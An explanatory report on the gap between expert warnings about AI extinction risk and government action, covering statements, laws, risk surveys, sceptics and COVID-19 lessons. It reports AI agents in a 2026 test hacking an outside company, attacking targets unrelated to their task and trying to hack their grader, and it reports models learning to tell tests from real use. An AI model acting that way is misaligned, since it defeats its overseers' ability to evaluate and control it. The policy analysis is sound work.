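# Why governments and the public lag behind expert warnings about AI, and the case for a social movement

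## Who has warned about AI, and what have they asked for?

Since 2023, many prominent AI researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Governments have moved more slowly, and their binding rules so far cover less than those giving the warnings have called for. Some people alarmed by this argue that only a social movement will change it, meaning sustained, organised collective action by people outside government to change policy or norms. Others doubt the risk, or accept it but doubt that mass campaigning would reduce it.

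### The danger in question

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Even a pandemic that killed one person in ten would not count, because the survivors could probably rebuild. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.

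The usual account of how superintelligence could lead to loss of control starts from the way developers build AI models. They train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on set tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model may score well because it has acquired the aim its developers intended, or because it has acquired a different aim that produces equally good scores in training, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Researchers call a model with the wrong aim misaligned. A weak misaligned model is a nuisance, but one that could plan over weeks and act through computer networks would be dangerous even without malice, because almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, gathers money and computing power, and avoids correction.

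AI capabilities may grow faster than anyone can test them when AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists researchers, governments and leading companies that had acknowledged this risk by the spring of 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, worried about "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe. Terrorists could use it to design a biological weapon, or a government or company that alone held the strongest systems could entrench itself permanently. Experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are.

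Press reports often mix up warnings, requests and binding commitments, which carry quite different weight. A warning is a claim that harm may come. A request is a call for somebody, usually a government, to do something about it. A binding commitment is a promise that an outside body can enforce, with serious penalties for whoever breaks it. A company's promise to restrain itself is not binding in this sense, even if its leaders are sincere.

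### From the pause letter to the International AI Safety Report

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, as well as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. They asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

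In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text. In a single sentence, its signers said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, joined him. The heads of three leading labs also signed, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Altman had already called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 blog post.

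The one-sentence statement of May 2023 was about as strong as a warning can be, since the people building the technology agreed that it might kill everyone. But it asked for almost nothing. It called for a "global priority" without specifying a measure, a deadline or who should act. That may be why so many people with so little else in common could sign it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, was far more specific. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did public figures from opposite ends of US politics, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, so outside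 critics and company heads could agree on the danger while disagreeing about whether to prohibit superintelligence.

Governments also commissioned their own assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Its job is to summarise evidence, so it makes no policy recommendations. In the second edition, published in February 2026, the experts judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but were improving in relevant ones such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so dangerous behaviour could go undetected in testing before release.

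### The summer of 2026

Five months later, during an internal test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The attack caused minimal economic damage and harmed nobody. Altman nonetheless called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", in a podcast quoted by Semafor, and said OpenAI had stopped training the model.

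People inside the industry had been growing louder before that. In January, Amodei had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, work together at machine speed. This is the essay's central image, but Kahn (2026) thought the essay worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likened political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Around June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for an international organisation that could make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI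 Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Anthropic had made a similar call the week before.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Notebookcheck counted 1,293 names within days, including Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, Pachocki, the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They also conceded that no single lab could realistically slow down alone (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed in *The Wall Street Journal*, writing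 that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

Within three weeks one lab did slow some of its work alone. On 18 August OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its next model, Astra, after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 2 September Anthropic had paused some training too, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). These pauses count for more than statements, but each company chose what to pause and could resume when it chose.

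Pachocki published his own essay in early September. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) quotes his hope for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, Pachocki also gave what he considered the best opposing argument, that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI, so stopping also has risks. He accepted this argument but denied that it could justify racing ahead regardless of the consequences. The next day Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

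### 12 September: the labs endorse a slower pace

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast. He gave two reasons. First, AI's growing ability to build its own successors had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a misaligned swarm might do with greater abilities. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

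Amodei distinguished this from the pause demanded in the March 2023 letter, which meant halting the training of more capable general-purpose models. Campaigners now usually propose such a pause through an international treaty. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, in his view, models could deceive, cheat and hack, and studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

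His plan has three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives an outside team, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as the finished model.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to arrange among themselves, so it needs government support.
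- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as these can be verified.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible global agreements by how feasible they are. The most feasible is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

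The other labs responded within hours. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk (whose rocket company SpaceX also builds AI) and Hassabis all wrote on social media that they agreed on the need for a slower pace. The leading labs' endorsement of a slowdown thus consisted of one long essay and three sets of posts. Altman went somewhat further. He called the embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would have them too, and said his company need not wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety.

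Anthropic's one firm promise that day was to let outsiders watch, and it set no limit on speed. Anthropic has since kept the promise, and evaluators have begun work there. Amodei had cited as a precedent the bank supervisors who sit among a bank's own staff. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objected that those supervisors matter because they are backed by a government that can impose serious penalties. He also doubted that a company preparing to sell shares could be trusted to restrain itself. His point about penalties holds even if Amodei's motives are good, because METR can report a broken promise but cannot fine anyone.

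### 23 September: the Security Council

Eleven days later the same executives took their case to the UN Security Council. France had convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke first, then Altman, then Amodei by video link.

OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He meant that AI could advance too fast for people to keep up or to intervene when they need to, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), a Chinese summary of the speech. He also warned that power could become concentrated in too few hands. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay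 under human control. His requests were more modest than that principle. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for common standards for testing and human oversight, so that countries can compare evidence and verify compliance, as well as rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments and technical experts.

Amodei called AI the most important issue in global security and said it could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed badly. He asked the UN Security Council to start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI*). He also wanted governments to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing them for misuse and loss of control. Britain's foreign secretary welcomed the appeal at the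 same meeting, but the White House science adviser rejected any new global governance structure.

Altman told the Council that "we have unilaterally slowed down in the past" and that OpenAI would do so again. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week before the meeting. These releases do not contradict pacing as Amodei defined it, since he never proposed to stop releasing models. But they do show how hard it is to check promises to slow down, because without an agreed rate, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is moving more slowly than it otherwise would.

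On 30 November, weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress, Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. How far governments lag behind the warnings therefore depends on which request they are measured against. A law like Amodei's would satisfy much of what the labs have asked for, but would bring the people who signed the 2025 call for a prohibition little closer to their goal.

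### Who would have to act

On either version, companies cannot supply most of what the signers want. Competitors need legal protection to agree on limits, a speed limit needs a regulator, and only states can conclude a treaty. Whether governments act depends largely on political will, meaning the willingness of office-holders to accept the political consequences of a measure. For limits on AI, those could include slower growth, angry investors and accusations that they handed the lead to China.

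Politicians make such sacrifices more readily when a constituency wants them to, meaning a group of voters they can identify and count, who will remember the issue at an election as pensioners remember a pension cut. The 1,293 lab employees who signed in July were eminent and well informed, but too few to swing a seat. Longer petitions have a different weakness, because politicians can learn little from a signature about how the signer will vote two years later. Organisers of a social movement try to make those votes predictable by recruiting people who will turn up more than once.

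## How much have governments done, and is it too little?

By December 2026 the European Union and California had binding laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, but neither law limits how fast companies may develop AI. The US federal government, which has the most direct power over the leading labs, relied on voluntary promises and informal pressure. The table compares the main warnings with what governments did.

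| Date | Warnings and requests | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Signers of the pause letter ask for a six-month halt or a moratorium | |
| May 2023 | Researchers and lab heads sign the one-sentence statement on extinction | |
| August 2023 | | China's rules for public generative AI services take effect (binding) |
| October 2023 | | US president Joe Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests (binding until Donald Trump revokes the order in January 2025) |
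| July 2024 | | Britain's new government promises binding rules for the most powerful models (no law since) |
| August 2024 | | The EU's AI Act enters into force (binding in stages) |
| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| August 2025 | | EU duties on general-purpose models begin, without penalties |
| September 2025 | | California's governor signs SB 53 (binding from January 2026) |
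| October 2025 | Signers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* ask for a prohibition | |
| June 2026 | | Trump asks labs to submit models for review before release (voluntary) |
| July 2026 | More than 1,200 lab employees ask the US government to help build tools for slowing AI | |
| August 2026 | | The European Commission gains power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models (binding) |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slower pace; he and Altman address the UN Security Council | Six companies sign a White House accord (voluntary) |
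| Early December 2026 | | Three bills or drafts in Congress would let the government block dangerous models (not law) |

California's law took effect 33 months after the pause letter, and the Commission could not punish companies for breaking the EU's duties on general-purpose models until 40 months after the letter. The EU moved even that quickly partly because the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the duties on general-purpose models to a bill they were already negotiating.

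### What the laws require

The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose AI normally apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Their developers must test them for dangerous abilities, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to assess risks including loss of control. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

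Other parts of the Act have been delayed. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on that same August day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay matters a good deal for present harms, but it has little effect on the risk of extinction because the start date for the duties on the most capable models did not change.

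California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to a yearly outside audit. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by parts of the industry. He argued that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security, since a smaller model in a sensitive setting might do more harm.

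A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. SB 53 lets outsiders find out whether a company has a plan and, to some extent, whether the company follows it, but it doesn't give any official the power to stop a release.

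Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the bill has stalled. China acted earlier than any Western government. Since August 2023, its companies have had to assess and register generative AI services before offering them to the public, though officials use those rules mainly to control the content they generate.

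US federal policy has changed direction twice. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order on his first day back in office, then partly reversed course in June 2026 with an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the resulting framework as voluntary. Officials finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

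The framework may be less voluntary than it looks. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders did not know in October which models it covered. According to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026), the administration had already stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A list of statutes therefore understates how much control Washington has. But this control depends on one president's wishes, and because the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials use it to prevent disasters or to reward and punish companies.

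### What governments did after the September appeals

Roytburg reports that Trump responded to Amodei's call for a slower pace by calling the existential threat a "hoax" and writing that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. On 22 September, the day before the lab heads spoke at the Security Council, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. ABC News reports that he gave the US lead over China as a reason. He added that the Justice Department would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

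Other leaders took the opposite side. A day earlier, the President of the Republic of Finland had posted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They asked for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models become dangerously capable. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among the signatories, but the United States and China did not sign, and Britain and France were missing from the first list. The request to "explore" is weak and the text commits nobody to a date, but heads of government had now asked for roughly what the lab heads were asking for.

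UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wanted a multilateral system with independent oversight. He recalled that even Cold War rivals had accepted the need to manage a shared existential danger (reported in 정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). French president Emmanuel Macron prioritized independence from the two AI powers. He proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model. That would spread control of the technology, but it would also add another developer at the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down.

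At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and keep them from hacking other systems, outside audits, and a review by an independent committee of each company's board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

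In early December the signers accepted dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

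This is better than the September text because a missed date is easy to see. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company may still ignore their findings.

Congress had meanwhile moved from deadlock to drafting detailed bills. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senators then worked on a tougher bill that would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, though it too would have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Their talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

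After the November elections, members of Congress proposed three stronger bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent organisations and set no binding federal safety standards.

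The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use. Developers would be liable when a model acts against third parties in ways the developers did not intend. Officials could also limit how fast a model's abilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which would let them ban fully automated research. It is the only one with backing from both parties, though only one Republican supports it.

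SAFE would put into law much of what Amodei asked for on 30 November. Hashim and colleagues argue that its weakness is timing. Emergency powers would start almost at once, but most measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed the draft immediately. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a misaligned swarm could become able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. Trump also opposes federal legislation, so SAFE would become law only if he changed his mind or two-thirds of each chamber supported it.

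EU law already requires risk assessment and testing, two of the things Amodei wants in a US statute. No act in the table limits the speed of AI research or puts evaluators permanently inside the labs. Campaigners want still more, and by their standard governments have barely started. In Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the president of the Future of Life Institute demands licences before development as well as before release, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

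### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

Having only a few laws would be reasonable if the danger were tiny, so judging whether governments have done too little requires an estimate of the risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median probability they gave for "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

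Other respondents answered a narrower question, about the same outcomes resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10%. The two medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome and should be less likely than all the ways combined. Many respondents were evidently expressing a rough sense of alarm rather than calculating a probability. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, although the researchers found little sign that worried people were more likely to reply.

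The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, got lower figures from a different method. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a tournament in which they debated risks for months and earned prizes for accuracy and persuasion. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median estimate was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have good records at predicting political and economic events. The debate hardly narrowed the difference.

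Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are resolved within a year or two, unlike the question of extinction. They also did worse than the specialists at predicting AI progress in mathematics. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This does not prove that superforecasters have underestimated the risk of extinction, but it is a reason not to treat the lowest estimate as the most expert one.

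Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests another source of disagreement: some experts don't know the arguments for worrying. Only about a fifth had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different aims would all seek resources. Those least worried about catastrophe tended to be least familiar with such ideas. They may be unworried because they haven't encountered the arguments, or they may have skipped the literature because it seemed implausible, and a survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The survey was done before the break-ins of 2026.

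### The case that governments have not failed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind most of the warnings. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity, which was transformative but took decades to change how factories worked. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow process of organisations adopting those products and reorganising around them. A model can improve in months, but a hospital or bank that wants to use it has to test it, insure it, train staff and satisfy regulators, and each step gives people time to notice faults.

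They also doubt that intelligence leads so readily to power. An AI system is dangerous when somebody lets it control things that matter, and companies have commercial reasons not to give an unreliable system that control. So they favour "resilience", meaning better defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more research into actual harms. They oppose licensing and other attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, since these create single points of failure and weaken competition. By this standard, SB 53 and the EU's reporting duties look about right, and the SAFE AI Act looks like an overreaction.

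The events of 2026 give some support to both sides of this argument. The Hugging Face break-in happened before any customer had adopted the model, so the slow pace of adoption could not protect anyone. Labs that use their own AI to do research can also skip most of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe. On the other hand, the damage was small, OpenAI stopped training the model, and Duball reports a class action against the company under an ordinary law, California's computer fraud statute. One would expect these corrections with a normal technology. The two sides disagree about whether they would come in time with a much more capable model.

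Another objection is that talk of extinction takes attention from existing harms. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) raised it in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the one-sentence statement appeared. They thought people using AI recklessly or maliciously would do serious damage long before any rogue system could. They also distrusted the company heads who signed the statement, who were well placed to gain from rules written around a future danger. They wrote that if the signers really believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres at once.

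The last point was a good one in 2023, when Lazar and colleagues could assume that most signers thought runaway AI needed a scientific advance nobody could foresee, but it has since weakened. Amodei now talks about the next year, and both his company and OpenAI have paused some training. Lazar and colleagues' worry about who gains power has held up better. That worry is also no argument against audits, liability or incident reporting, which help with fraud and discrimination as well as with loss of control. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether warnings about extinction crowd out concern for present harms.

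A third argument is that governments can act too early. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma: governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but by the time they know what to fix, change has become difficult. Rules written too soon may regulate the wrong thing. SB 1047 and the EU's Act both depend partly on how much computing a model took to train. That is an increasingly poor guide to its abilities, because developers can now also improve a model by giving it more time to work on each problem. Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more than large ones, and delays postpone whatever good AI would do.

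Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave a version of this argument in September 2026. Duball quotes him as saying that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the AI principles set out by a House task force, which had reported less than two years earlier. This shows how quickly detailed rules can become outdated. It also shows the problem with waiting for the technology to settle down before making rules, since AI is still changing.

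Other sceptics in 2026 relied less on theory. Trump claimed that AI's critics were "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). Climate scientists made no such prediction, so the comparison has no bearing on AI forecasts, many of which have been underestimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown. His company sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, which is a reason to scrutinise his judgement but does not refute it. Londono (2026) was more careful. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he welcomed the White House accord as a path towards an industry standard for self-regulation, but granted that it left important questions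 open.

### What would a small chance of extinction justify?

Someone can think governments have done too little without believing that disaster is likely. The lowest of the survey medians above is the superforecasters' 0.38%. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a 0.38% chance of everyone dying amounts to about 31 million expected deaths, in the range of the higher estimates for COVID-19's toll. A measure that cut this risk by a tenth would save 3.1 million lives on average. If the risk is 3%, the AI specialists' median, the same measure would save nearly 25 million. Neither figure includes future generations, whose loss is the main reason philosophers treat extinction as worse than other disasters.

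Safety measures can cause deaths too, if they delay useful AI. Suppose that new medicines and other benefits from AI would save a million lives a year, and that official reviews delayed every model by 30 days. The benefits would all arrive a month later, and about 82,000 more people would die. On the superforecasters' estimate, the reviews would be worth it if they removed more than 1/380 of the extinction risk. A three-year halt is much harder to justify on the same assumptions. It would lead to 3 million deaths, so it would have to remove about a tenth of the risk to break even. On the specialists' estimate, it would need to remove only a little over 1%.

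The figure of a million lives a year is invented, and it would be larger if AI were going to cure cancer soon. With a figure ten times larger, the short review is harder to justify but still plausible. The economist Charles Jones reached a similar view in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) by comparing AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. He estimated that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and noted that many experts put the risk from AI at least that high.

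Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the first step. An insurer can price the risk of a house fire because thousands of houses have burned, but there are no past AI extinctions to count, and multiplying a guess by 8.2 billion still gives a guess. They are right that the 0.38% and 3% estimates are uncertain, but rejecting them does not justify acting as though the risk were zero. To defend the present level of regulation on cost grounds, a sceptic must think that the risk is far below even the superforecasters' median, or that the proposed rules would hardly reduce it.

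A rule could even increase the risk. If a US limit on the pace of AI development let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead, the rule would do more harm than good, however high the risk was to begin with. This is a strong objection to a long halt by one country, but a weak one to incident reporting or outside testing, which take little time and would give competitors little advantage.

Governments already require much more certainty in other industries. US aviation regulators want system failures that would bring down an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," Nick Reese, a former technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News for a September story. Aircraft makers can meet their standard because they have decades of data from crashes and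 tests, and AI developers have no equivalent yet. This lack of data is a reason to make testing and reporting compulsory, which only the EU and a few US states have begun to do. Even the superforecasters' estimate is nearly four times the 0.1% that Altman called unacceptable at the Security Council.

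## What do the failures before and after COVID-19 show about ignored warnings?

Before COVID-19, scientists, international bodies and governments' own planners agreed that a severe pandemic would come sooner or later, and the main precautions were cheap. Most governments still did little. They can explain their slow response to AI by pointing out that experts disagree about the risk, but they couldn't explain their inaction on pandemics that way. COVID-19 is therefore a useful test of how governments respond to a warning that hardly anyone disputes.

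### The warnings of 2019

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* came out on 18 September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan reported a cluster of strange pneumonia cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up the Board, a panel of 15 politicians, agency heads and scientists, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The Board warned of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and cost almost 5% of the world economy. It named the right kind of disease, but it based the death toll on the influenza of 1918 and was not forecasting COVID-19, which has killed about 7 million people by official counts and perhaps two to four times as many by estimates of excess deaths.

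They had also estimated what preparation would cost. Most countries needed to spend only one or two dollars per person per year, and a worldwide investment of $1.9–3.4 billion a year would bring more than $30 billion in benefits. Yet in 2018 only a third of countries had the capacities that the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty, require of all of them. Fifty-nine countries had written national plans, but none had fully funded one. G7 leaders had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries prepare, but had not monitored whether anyone followed through. The Board blamed a lack of lasting political will. It gave governments until September 2020 to take a list of first steps, and by the end of that month COVID-19 had killed about a million people.

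In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and even the 60 high-income countries averaged 51.9, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). Fewer than 5% of countries required a yearly test of their emergency operations centres.

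The United States ranked first in the Global Health Security Index with a score of 83.5, and Britain ranked second with 77.9. In 2020, both had some of the highest death rates among rich countries. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reports the finding in its title for the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative replied in *Risky Business* that people had misread the top score as proof of readiness, when the main finding was that no country was ready.

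Later research gave the index more support. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the link had vanished, and by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55). Part of the explanation may be that well-prepared countries count more of their dead. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for undercounting and for the age of each population. After these corrections, a 10% higher score went with a death rate about 10% lower 300 days into a country's outbreak, though the margin of error reached zero effect.

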